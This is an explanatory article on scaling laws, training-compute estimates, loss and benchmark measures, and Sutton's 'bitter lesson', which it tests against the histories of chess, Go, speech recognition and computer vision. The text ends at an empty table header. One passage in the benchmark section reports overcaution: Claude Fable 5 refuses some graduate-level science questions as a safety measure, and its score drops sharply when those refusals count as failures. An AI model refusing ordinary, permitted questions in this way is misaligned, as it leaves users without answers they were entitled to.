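# Scaling laws and the bitter lesson: computing power and AI performance since 2012

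## Training compute, loss and benchmarks: the basic measures

Scaling laws in artificial intelligence are formulas that relate a system's performance to its size, the amount of data it was trained on and the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers find them by training many systems and fitting a curve to the results. The "bitter lesson" is the computer scientist Rich Sutton's claim, in a 2019 essay of that name, that over the history of the field, general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Since 2012, developers have increased the computation used to train their leading systems several-fold every year, and the systems have improved as it grew. It is harder to determine how much of the improvement the computation explains. That requires distinguishing a few quantities that tend to move together, mainly the computation used in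 training, the system's prediction error and its test scores.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photo or codes that stand for words. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called parameters, and adds up the results. The last layer's numbers stand for an answer. At the start of training the parameters are random, so the answers are useless.

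Training adjusts a network's parameters. In the forward pass, a program runs a batch of examples through the network and measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers to calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter the error. The program then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process with the next batch. Training set all 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI presented in 2020.

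Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition, and most of the operations can run at the same time. That suits a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that manufacturers first built to draw video games, because it has thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel. One operation on decimal numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it does per second, or FLOP/s. The V100, the Nvidia GPU on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, peaks at 125 trillion FLOP/s with short, 16-bit numbers.

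A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Its training begins with pretraining, where it repeatedly predicts the next token across a very large body of text. The text itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label it. Later stages shape how the model uses what it has learned. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model tries a maths problem, a program checks the result, and training makes attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. According to Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, pretraining gives the model its knowledge and the later stages let it access that knowledge. Using the finished model to answer questions is called inference. It needs only forward passes and leaves the parameters unchanged.

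### Two ways to estimate training compute

Training compute is usually defined as the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) needed to train the final version of a system. This definition appears in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models. It excludes trial runs, abandoned versions and everything the model computes once people start using it, so a developer's total compute use is larger, sometimes much larger.

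Companies often do not publish the number, but anyone who knows the size of the model and the amount of text can work it out closely enough:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the rule C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, and researchers still rely on it. For example, *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a testbed for methods of fitting scaling laws, uses the same factor of 6. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, explains that the backward pass takes about twice as much compute because the program has to calculate how the error depends on the parameters and also on each layer's inputs, so that it can pass the error further back. Each of these two calculations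 takes about as much compute as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds about 4 FLOP, for a total of 6 per parameter per token.

For GPT-3 the sum is short:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) did the same calculation in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. They used the exact count of 174.6 billion parameters and got 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, which they also gave as 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is an older unit, equal to the work a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does in a day. D counts every token processed, including repeats. GPT-3 processed its copy of Wikipedia 3.4 times on average, but less than half of its largest source, a filtered crawl of the web.

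The rule leaves out some of the computation in attention, the step in these models where each token draws on the tokens before it. That computation grows with the length of the text the model takes in at once. GPT-3 took in 2,048 tokens, and for a network of its dimensions, the formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gives no more than about 1.4 percent extra computation, so omitting it barely changes the estimate. For a network of the same shape trained on stretches of 131,072 tokens, the omitted term would add almost 90 percent, and the rule's estimate would be much too low. The rule also needs adjusting for "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of the network for any given token. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how the group fills in its database, counts only the active part.

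When the size of the model or its data is secret, there may still be enough information about the machines:

C = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

Epoch AI uses ImageGPT, an image model, as an example. OpenAI reported that training it took roughly 2,500 V100-days, equivalent to running 2,500 V100s for one day. With a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s per V100, 86,400 seconds in a day and an assumed 30 percent of peak performance, this comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

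The 30 percent figure is the least reliable part of this estimate. A chip's data sheet gives its speed when every arithmetic unit is busy, but in a large training run the units spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI estimates that large runs typically reach 30 to 50 percent of the data-sheet speed, while one published estimate for GPT-3 was 25 percent. At that rate, a single V100 would have needed about 320 years to train GPT-3, and 10,000 of them would have needed about 12 days.

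Both methods give only rough figures for many recent models. Epoch AI attaches 90 percent ranges to its estimates, which extend a factor of 3 either way for those it rates as confident, 10 for likely ones and 31 for speculative ones. The GPT-4 estimate is speculative because it rests on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. For some models, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores, and it warns against using those entries to study how scores depend on compute, because the reasoning would be circular.

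Inference requires only the forward pass, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a third of the roughly 6 FLOP needed in training. A model therefore has to process three times as many tokens in use as it did in training before inference uses as much compute as the training run. For GPT-3, that is 900 billion tokens.

### Loss and benchmark scores

In pretraining, the loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.69 at 50 percent, 1.39 at 25 percent and 4.61 at 1 percent. The loss is the average penalty over every token in a text that the model did not train on. Lower is better, and zero would mean the model predicted every token correctly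 with certainty.

This quantity is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always split its probability equally among three tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 3.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is often the percentage of right answers. One old benchmark, LAMBADA, shows how the two measures relate, because researchers can score it both ways. The task is to supply the last word of a passage. Brown and colleagues ran GPT-3 on it without any examples, then with one worked example in front of the question, then with several:

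| What GPT-3 saw first | Right answers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No example | 76.2% | 3.00 |
| One example | 72.5% | 3.35 |
| Several examples | 86.4% | 1.92 |

Higher accuracy goes with lower perplexity here, as it usually does. The score varied by 14 points across the three rows, even though the parameters were identical. Part of the difficulty was the format, because a prompt without examples doesn't show that the passage has to end after exactly one word.

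Loss can also improve while a benchmark score stays the same, because loss registers gradual gains that a right-or-wrong test misses. Suppose a model raises its probability for the right answer from 1 percent to 30 percent while a wrong answer stays at 40 percent. Its loss on that token falls from 4.6 to 1.2, but its benchmark score does not change because its top choice is still wrong. A little more training might then make the right answer its top choice, and the score would jump.

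That is one reason Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare their models by loss. But a loss figure applies only to the text it was measured on. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a test covering 546 kinds of English and code rather than assume that a model that fits one kind well will fit the others. Cotra and Denain (2026) point out in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's own series for 13 models uses one fixed sample of the company's code, which makes the models comparable on that sample. Comparing models from different companies is harder. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that models get different scores just because they split text into different tokens, and that loss captures only pretraining and so misses "at least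 half the picture".

Benchmark scores are closer to what people want from a model, but they depend on choices that have little to do with ability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, refuses some science questions as a safety measure. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, it scored 93.18 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but 55.56 percent when refusals counted as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th. Test questions can also leak into the training text, as happened with GPT-3, where a bug in the filter let some overlaps through and retraining would have cost too much. Scores also cannot exceed 100 percent, so a benchmark that most models have nearly solved cannot show further progress. Epoch AI tries to avoid this ceiling with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks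 into one open-ended scale.

### Growth rates and logarithmic axes

Sources on AI progress express growth as a multiple per year, as orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, or as a doubling time. Compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The base-10 logarithm of 5 is 0.70, so this is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. The doubling time in months is 12 × log 2 ÷ log 5, or 5.2.

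| Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41× | 0.15 | 24 months | 5.7× |
| 2.5× | 0.40 | 9.1 months | 98× |
| 5× | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 3,125× |
| 10× | 1.00 | 3.6 months | 100,000× |

Small differences in the yearly growth rate compound. Five years of growth at 4× a year comes to about 1,000×, compared with about 3,000× at 5× a year.

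*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) plots systems from 1952 to 2022 whose training compute ranged from tens of thousands of FLOP to nearly 10²⁴. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so each equal step up multiplies the value by the same amount. On an ordinary axis, almost every point would lie along the bottom. With evenly spaced years on the horizontal axis, steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

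Scaling laws need logarithmic spacing on both axes, because they are power laws. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a given factor always multiplies the other by some fixed factor. For loss L and compute C the simplest form is

L = a × C⁻ᵇ

and taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log a − b × log C, the equation of a straight line that slopes down at rate b. Say b is 0.05 and the loss starts at 3.00. Ten times the compute brings it to 2.67, a hundred times to 2.38 and a thousand times to 2.12. Every tenfold increase takes off the same 11 percent, but the absolute gain shrinks each time, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. On ordinary axes this looks like a curve that is flattening out. On logarithmic axes it is a line that shows no sign of stopping. People who look at the same data can come away with opposite impressions, and it is worth checking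 the axes before believing either. If there is also a floor below which the loss cannot fall, the line bends and levels off as it nears it.

### Landmark systems, 2012 to 2026

These are for orientation only. Most of the dates from September 2024 to March 2026 come from Epoch AI.

- **2012:** AlexNet, an image-recognition network that three researchers at the University of Toronto trained on two GPUs.
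- **Late 2015:** AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system.
- **2017:** The Transformer, the network design behind most later language models, from Google; and AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without records of human games.
- **2020:** GPT-3, from OpenAI.
- **November 2022:** ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched with a model from its GPT-3.5 series.
- **March 2023:** GPT-4.
- **September 2024:** o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.
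- **March and April 2025:** Gemini 2.5 Pro, from Google DeepMind, and OpenAI's o3.
- **August 2025:** GPT-5.
- **November 2025:** Gemini 3 Pro.
- **March 2026:** GPT-5.4 Pro.
- **June 2026:** Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic.
- **By November 2026:** GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest named model in OpenAI's published loss figures.

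## Sutton's bitter lesson and the cases behind it

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods win "by a large margin". Sutton was then at the University of Alberta and DeepMind, and had spent his career on reinforcement learning. The essay, dated 13 March 2019, is about a thousand words long and contains no measurements or references. Its evidence is four short histories, of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers in all four fields published what they built and how well it worked, so readers can check the histories.

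### The argument

The argument starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. If the price halves every two years, a research group with a fixed budget can buy 2.8 times as much computation after three years and about 1,000 times as much after twenty. Computers change little over the life of one project, so researchers turn to their own understanding of the problem. They build into the program what a strong chess player looks for, or how the vocal tract shapes a vowel. According to Sutton, this always helps in the short term and is satisfying to do.

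Progress from hand-written rules then slows, because a faster machine applies a rule about rooks sooner but doesn't improve it. Sutton names two classes of method that do improve with more computation, search and learning. Search means trying many possible moves or answers and comparing the results, and a faster machine can try more of them. Learning means adjusting a program from examples or from its own experience, and more computation allows more examples and a larger network. Once computation is cheap enough, a system built around search or learning overtakes the hand-built ones.

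Sutton also thinks that building knowledge into a program hinders progress. It takes time away from work on general methods, and people become attached to the approach they have invested in. The added rules complicate the program, which makes it harder to scale up.

### History, forecast and advice

The essay contains a claim about the past, a forecast and some advice, and each could be right without the others.

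Sutton's historical argument holds only if the winning systems contained less human knowledge than the losing ones and won because they used more computation, rather than because of a better algorithm or a bigger dataset that arrived at the same time. Showing that the winners used more computation is not enough, because nearly every later program uses more than nearly every earlier one. The four fields would also have to be typical, and Sutton chose them himself as prominent examples.

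Sutton forecasts that the pattern will continue. That requires computation to keep getting cheaper, and search and learning to keep turning it into better results. Sutton writes only that search and learning "seem to scale arbitrarily", which is an extrapolation from the same cases. He also gives no date. In his notes on the essay, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen asks whether "ultimately" means in 5 years, 20 or 100.

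Sutton advises researchers to stop building human knowledge into their systems and to work on methods that scale with computation. Even if his history and forecast are right, this is good advice only for someone who can wait for results and has access to the computation. A company that needs a working speech recognizer next year could accept his account of the past and still hire linguists. The advice also assumes that the two kinds of work compete. Sutton concedes that they "need not run counter to each other", but says that in practice they tend to.

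### Chess

A conventional chess program searches possible sequences of moves and uses an evaluation function to score the position at the end of each one. In 1988, Deep Thought became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play, searching about 700,000 positions a second. IBM's Deep Blue, built by some of the same engineers, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It ran on 30 linked computers, each with 16 custom chess chips, and searched about 200 million positions a second, nearly 300 times as many as Deep Thought.

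Sutton presents the match as a victory for "massive, deep search" over researchers who had relied on their understanding of chess. His account leaves out the evaluation function. Deep Blue scored positions with roughly 8,000 features, as Nielsen points out, and many of them encoded expert knowledge. One feature applied to rooks blocked by a pawn. If the pawn could capture an enemy pawn, and so might soon leave the file, the rook got about half the credit it would have had on an open file. Deep Blue's builders considered this feature critical in the second game against Kasparov. They added many others after experts studied games that the earlier machines had lost.

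Deep Blue's engineers set out to put every evaluation term they could find in chess books onto the chip. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, described speed as important but secondary. Deep Blue's 1997 victory went against the hope of using knowledge to avoid so much search, but the winning machine used chess knowledge too.

Hsu's article also supports Sutton's premise about prices. Hsu expected that a single chip made with a newer manufacturing process would be faster than the sustained speed of the whole machine.

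Chess fit the historical claim much better twenty years later. In December 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which started from random play and knew only the rules. It trained on about 44 million games against itself in roughly nine hours, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025), and beat Stockfish, the best conventional program of the time. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. AlphaZero used much more computation on each position because it evaluated positions with a neural network, and most of the computation had gone into training that network beforehand.

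AlphaZero kept the rules and a general search procedure but nothing hand-made in the evaluation. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes it as the first program to show that a program could be both general and strong, and adds that game-specific methods had worked well in chess until then, two decades after Deep Blue. Nielsen guesses, while admitting he has no evidence, that Deep Blue would have easily beaten an AlphaZero built in 1997.

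### Go

Go offers a much closer test, because DeepMind built several versions of one program and measured them against each other.

Go is far larger than chess. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position and a game lasts about 80 moves, which gives around 10¹²³ possible sequences. A Go player has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, which gives around 10³⁶⁰. Nobody managed to write a good evaluation function for Go. From 2006 the best programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays many quick games to the end from a position and favors the moves that win most often. With hand-made patterns to guide these games, the programs reached the level of a strong amateur.

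DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks to play Go. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a network to predict human players' moves, using 30 million positions from games between people. It was right 57.0 percent of the time, compared with 44.4 percent for the best earlier system. With only the raw board and recent moves as input, it was right 55.7 percent of the time, so the extra features computed from the position added little.

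Versions of the network then played each other, and training made the network more likely to choose moves that had led to wins. A second network learned from 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, to estimate who would win. During a match, the first network suggested moves to examine, and the program evaluated the resulting positions using both the second network's estimates and the results of quick games played to the end.

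AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. Against Fan Hui it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Human knowledge still helped, since the network trained on human moves guided the search better than the stronger self-play network did. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a wider range of promising moves. More hardware helped too. A version running on 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs won 77 percent of its games against one with 48 processors and 8 GPUs, which is a fairly clean measurement of what computation adds by itself.

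The human games went in 2017. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started AlphaGo Zero with random parameters and trained it in a loop:

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, guided by its network, and this search usually finds a better move than the network would have picked alone.
2. Training adjusts the network so that its first guess comes closer to the result of the search, and so that it predicts the winner more accurately.
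3. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which are stronger in turn.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero outperformed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, which DeepMind had trained over several months. After 72 hours, it beat that version by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's TPU chips while the older version used 48.

In three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games. At 0.4 seconds a move and about 150 moves a game, playing them one after another would have taken more than nine years, so roughly a thousand games must have been running at any time. In total, the program ran something like a trillion simulations.

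A second, larger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days on 29 million games. Silver and colleagues then ran a tournament that allowed five seconds a move. On the Elo scale they used, a 200-point lead means winning about 75 percent of games.

| Version | Human games in training | Chips used in play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
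| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Master is the most informative row because the program used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and kept the hand-made features. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11, so starting without human knowledge did not hold the program back and may well have helped. But Zero was rated only 327 points above Master, while Master, which still used human knowledge, was rated 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee. Much of the improvement therefore came from better general methods. In a separate comparison on the same training data, switching to a newer type of network from image recognition added over 600 points, and merging the program's two networks into one added about 600 more.

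These were human ideas, but not about Go. The result supports Sutton's claim that general methods beat built-in knowledge. It does not support the stronger reading, that only computation matters, because people had to invent the methods that used it so effectively. Search also remained essential. Without any lookahead, the 40-day network was rated 3,055, below even the version that played Fan Hui.

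Silver and colleagues also list the knowledge that AlphaGo Zero kept. It had the complete rules and a scoring method, its network matched the 19 × 19 grid of the board, and its training used the fact that a rotated or reflected Go position is equivalent to the original.

### Speech recognition

Sutton's account of speech recognition begins with a competition that DARPA, the US defense research agency, sponsored in the 1970s. He says that statistical methods, which used hidden Markov models and did much more computation, beat special methods that used knowledge of words, phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) and the vocal tract.

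A hidden Markov model treats speech as a chain of hidden states, such as parts of phonemes. Each state has a probability of leading to each possible next state, and a probability of producing each kind of sound. To recognize a sentence, the program looks for the chain of states most likely to have produced the recording.

In 1971 a group of scientists proposed a five-year program to build a system that could understand connected speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary and get the meaning wrong less than 10 percent of the time. Raj Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* describes the systems that Carnegie Mellon University built for the program.

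Hearsay-I, from 1972, had separate modules for sounds, grammar and meaning, and on average it got 69 percent of sentences wrong. Dragon, from 1974, put all of this into a single Markov model and searched every path through it. It got 51 percent of sentences wrong and ran 5 to 10 times slower. So far this agrees with Sutton, because the more general model used more computation and made fewer mistakes.

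Harpy, not Dragon, was the first system to meet the targets, in September 1976. It got the meaning wrong 5 percent of the time with a vocabulary of 1,011 words. Harpy used Dragon's single network of grammar and pronunciations but left out the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. At each step it kept only the paths that scored close to the best one, a method called beam search, whereas Dragon had searched every path. Harpy ran about ten times faster than the target required. Hearsay-II, a more elaborate successor to Hearsay-I, got the meaning wrong 16 percent of the time with the same grammar and ran 2 to 20 times slower than Harpy.

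The winner was therefore a hybrid, and it used less computation than its knowledge-based rival. Reddy drew a lesson nearly opposite to Sutton's, calling the project one of the few examples in AI where adding knowledge made a system both faster and more accurate.

Sutton's account of the following decades is better supported. Hidden Markov models, whose probabilities programs estimated from recordings, became the standard approach in the 1980s. Researchers at IBM led much of this work, and KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program* dates Robert Mercer's remark there that "there is no data like more data" to 1985. These systems still relied on phonemes and on pronunciation dictionaries written by people. Around 2010 deep neural networks began to take over the step that matches sounds to states, and later systems learned to go from audio to text with little of the old structure. Sutton mentions "huge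 training sets" as well as more computation when describing this last stage. The two grew together, so we cannot determine from the history of speech recognition how much each contributed.

### Computer vision

Early vision researchers specified the features their programs should look for. Sutton lists edges, simple solid shapes called generalized cylinders, and SIFT features, which describe a patch of an image by the directions in which its brightness changes. AlexNet, a neural network, displaced these methods. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) describe it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their 2012 paper with a new prologue.

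In the ImageNet contest, programs sorted photos into 1,000 categories. The usual measure was top-five error, the share of photos for which the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. In 2012 a variant of AlexNet had a top-five error of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the next best entry. The gap was unusually large, and it led the field to turn to deep neural networks.

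AlexNet learned its own features from almost unprocessed pixel values, but its designers also built in assumptions about images. They wrote that a model for this task needs "lots of prior knowledge to compensate for all the data we do not have". Much of that knowledge was in the convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. This assumes that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern useful in one part of the image will be useful in another. It greatly reduces the number of parameters the network has to learn. The designers also trained on shifted and mirrored copies of each photo, since these changes don't alter what the photo shows. The copies multiplied the training set by 2,048, although they were very similar to one another, and without them the designers would have had to use a much smaller network.

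Available computing power had grown enormously since the 1980s, when researchers first trained networks of this general kind and were disappointed by the results. In their prologue, Krizhevsky and colleagues explain that deep networks had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation". AlexNet had both, training for five to six days on two GPUs with 1.2 million labeled images, while most earlier collections had held tens of thousands. A simpler artificial neuron also made a network learn six times faster in a smaller test, and Krizhevsky and colleagues say they could not have experimented with such large networks without it.

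Of the four cases, vision is probably the best evidence for the historical claim about built-in knowledge, but it is weaker evidence that computation was the cause. "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" reported in 2012 that its experiments suggested results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets", and that forecast held up very well.

### Earlier versions of the idea

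Others had said most of this before Sutton. In a 1976 note, "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence", the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that AI researchers badly underestimated how much computing power their problems required. In a 1998 article he estimated that matching the human brain would take about 100 trillion instructions a second, and he expected affordable machines to reach that level in the 2020s. He focused mainly on hardware, arguing that programs were poor because computers were far too small, and that the programs improved as researchers got access to faster machines.

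Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, all at Google, made a similar case for data in "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" (2009). They observed that simple models with a lot of data tend to beat elaborate models with less. They thought speech recognition and translation had succeeded largely because people already transcribe and translate for their own purposes, which produces a huge supply of examples. This explanation differs from Sutton's, since faster chips would not help much in a field without such examples. In games, self-play avoids the problem because the program uses computation to generate its own examples.

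By 2017 the idea was common among neural network researchers. The AlexNet prologue says that methods that depend on careful hand-engineering do not scale as well as a powerful general learning procedure. When AlphaGo Zero appeared, the computer scientist Satinder Singh wrote that systems using reinforcement learning can do much better than those relying on human expertise, as Axios reported in *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). Sutton combined these observations into a recurring pattern and added the claim that relying on human knowledge eventually holds a field back.

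### The contents of minds

Sutton's second general point is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. These belong to an outside world of endless complexity, so researchers should build in only the methods that can find and capture that complexity. He wants systems to make discoveries themselves, and argues that building in human discoveries makes it harder to see how discovery works.

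This could be true even if computation stopped getting cheaper, because it is a claim about how much there is to know. It is also harder to test. The Go programs provide a small example involving symmetry, one of the items on Sutton's list. The AlphaGo team noticed that forcing a network's filters to be symmetrical can help when the network is small but hurts when it is large, because it stops the filters from picking out particular asymmetric patterns. AlphaGo Zero still used rotations and reflections in its training and search. AlphaZero used neither, and *Learning to Play* reports that it slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero.

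Computer vision supports Sutton's argument less well. He says that modern vision networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", and an invariance of this kind is a symmetry that people built into the network. He evidently considers such assumptions general enough to be acceptable, but his essay contains no rule for deciding which assumptions are. The roboticist Rodney Brooks cited this kind of human design in his reply, *A Better Lesson* (2019), published six days after Sutton's essay.

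## Objections to the bitter lesson, and how language models fit it

Brooks gave six reasons for thinking Sutton wrong, and several share the complaint that people still do the hard thinking in a learning system, but at a different stage. People have to choose the network and the training procedure. They also have to collect the pictures and supply the labels, which are themselves human knowledge.

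Brooks gives the example of a network trained for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person would make that mistake, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. But the color a camera records depends on the light, and the network had not learned to correct for that from tens of millions of images. It might learn to do so from a larger set, but Brooks calls this approach "sleight of hand", because preparing those images and labels builds in just as much knowledge as programming the color correction directly.

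The best reply to Brooks is that a good network design can serve for thousands of problems, while a color-correction stage helps only with color. Google's researchers designed the Transformer for translation, and developers have since used it for code, images and protein structures. Brooks's point about labels is stronger, because each new task needs new ones. He concludes, correctly, that every success so far has "required substantial amounts of human ingenuity", so computation doesn't do everything by itself. That conclusion is compatible with Sutton's advice, which is about where researchers should apply their ingenuity.

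### The cost of data and computation

Brooks also objected that the methods needed too much data. Datasets could hold billions of examples of things that a person learns from a handful. Years later, *Headroom for AI development*, an essay on the machine learning blog hunch.net, still put the gap at four orders of magnitude for language, based on a model that trained on 10 trillion tokens and was generally weaker than GPT-4. That estimate implies that a person needs about a billion tokens. This inefficiency is a serious flaw, but an inefficient method can still perform best if its users can get the data and pay for the computation.

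Brooks doubted that researchers could keep paying for more computation. Some chip designers were reporting that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was stretching from one year to twenty. Nielsen was less worried. He guessed that computation per dollar might still improve by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades, through specialized chips and circuits stacked in three dimensions. He also expected many organizations to start spending millions of dollars on training, at a time when few would spend more than a few thousand. As he notes, bigger budgets are different from cheaper computation. Sutton's argument starts from falling prices, which help everyone, while only rich organizations can increase their spending that much. Brooks was right that the largest training runs would become too expensive for university departments, but so far he has been wrong that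 AI could not get much further by using more computation.

His worry that each new machine learning problem would need its own special chips has held up less well. Most neural networks mainly use the same multiplications and additions. Google ran AlphaGo on its TPU chips in 2016, a year before the Transformer existed, and later trained Transformers on newer versions of them.

### When data are scarce

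Max Welling, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, replied to Sutton in April 2019 with an essay called "Do We Still Need Models or Just More Data and Compute?" He agreed that computation had driven much of the progress, but argued that data mattered too. A researcher with plenty of data can let a flexible program find the pattern, but human knowledge has to fill the gaps when data is scarce.

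A falling ball shows the trade-off. Someone who knows that the distance fallen grows with the square of the time needs only one good measurement to predict every other drop. A flexible network without the formula needs many measurements, and may still go wrong on drops longer than those it was trained on. But if air resistance matters, the formula is slightly wrong, and the network will do better with enough measurements.

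Go supports Sutton's argument well because a program can generate as many games as it needs by playing against itself. Self-driving cars have no comparable source of data, and they have the least data about the rare situations where mistakes are most dangerous.

Nielsen collected similar views from scientists. The physicist Kyle Cranmer told him that some problems in lattice field theory, a way of calculating how particles interact, are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable once researchers enforce the known symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind thought the bitter lesson applied more in fields where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

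A defender of Sutton would answer that scarcity doesn't last. Rezende's examples included protein folding, where DeepMind built the geometry of rotation into AlphaFold 2. For AlphaFold 3, in 2024, the company dropped the built-in geometry and trained on randomly rotated copies instead, and the predictions improved. AlphaFold 3 still used alignments of related proteins, so it gave up only some of the biological knowledge in its design. The change supports Sutton over several years, but it came too late for a biologist who needed a structure in 2021.

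### Convolution, the Transformer and other built-in structure

Convolution builds in the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks thought that making a network learn this for itself would increase the computation needed for learning "by many orders of magnitude". In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tried something close to that with the Vision Transformer, which has very little of convolution's built-in structure. It cuts a picture into square patches and handles them much as a language model handles words.

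After training on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, the Vision Transformer scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. After training on up to 300 million images, it overtook them and reached the same performance with two to four times less computation. Brooks was right that removing an assumption has a drawback, but the drawback was mainly a need for more data, and it was far smaller than he expected.

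The Transformer also has built-in assumptions. It takes its input in tokens, lets each token draw on others and uses the same parameters at every position. These choices reflect very little about grammar or meaning, which is presumably why the design works on so many kinds of data. A commenter on Brooks's post sensibly suggests encoding knowledge "in a way that constrains incorrect solutions but not correct solutions", but adds that it is not at all obvious how to do this. Researchers often learn which assumptions were harmless only after someone trains a larger system without them, so the bitter lesson is harder to apply to a new project than to past ones.

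### Chosen cases and an undated forecast

Sutton picked four fields in which general methods won. Nielsen responds with counterexamples from other fields. Nobody builds operating systems or pocket calculators with deep learning, and better algorithms from human understanding have contributed far more to factoring large numbers than faster chips have. Nielsen thinks that excluding these as non-AI problems defines AI as whatever the older methods found difficult, which would make the lesson true by definition.

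This objection has some merit, but Sutton was writing about AI research, where his critics mostly point to hybrids such as Deep Blue. A better counterexample would be a problem in perception, language or games where a system built on expert knowledge stayed ahead while computation grew a thousandfold.

A defender of the bitter lesson can also ask for more time whenever a hand-built system is ahead, because Sutton set no date for "the long run". In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in an episode titled *Richard Sutton*, that the lesson was an empirical observation about 70 years of history and "doesn't necessarily have to apply to the next 70 years". An observation about the past is much easier to defend than a law, but less useful for planning research.

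### Twenty years of computer vision papers

Yousefi and Collins (2024), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, looked at a sample that nobody had chosen for its winners. They drew about 200 papers at random from each year of CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, from 2005 to 2024. Three language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) read the titles and abstracts and scored each paper from 0 to 10 on five scales:

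| Scale | What a high score means | Agreement between the models (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
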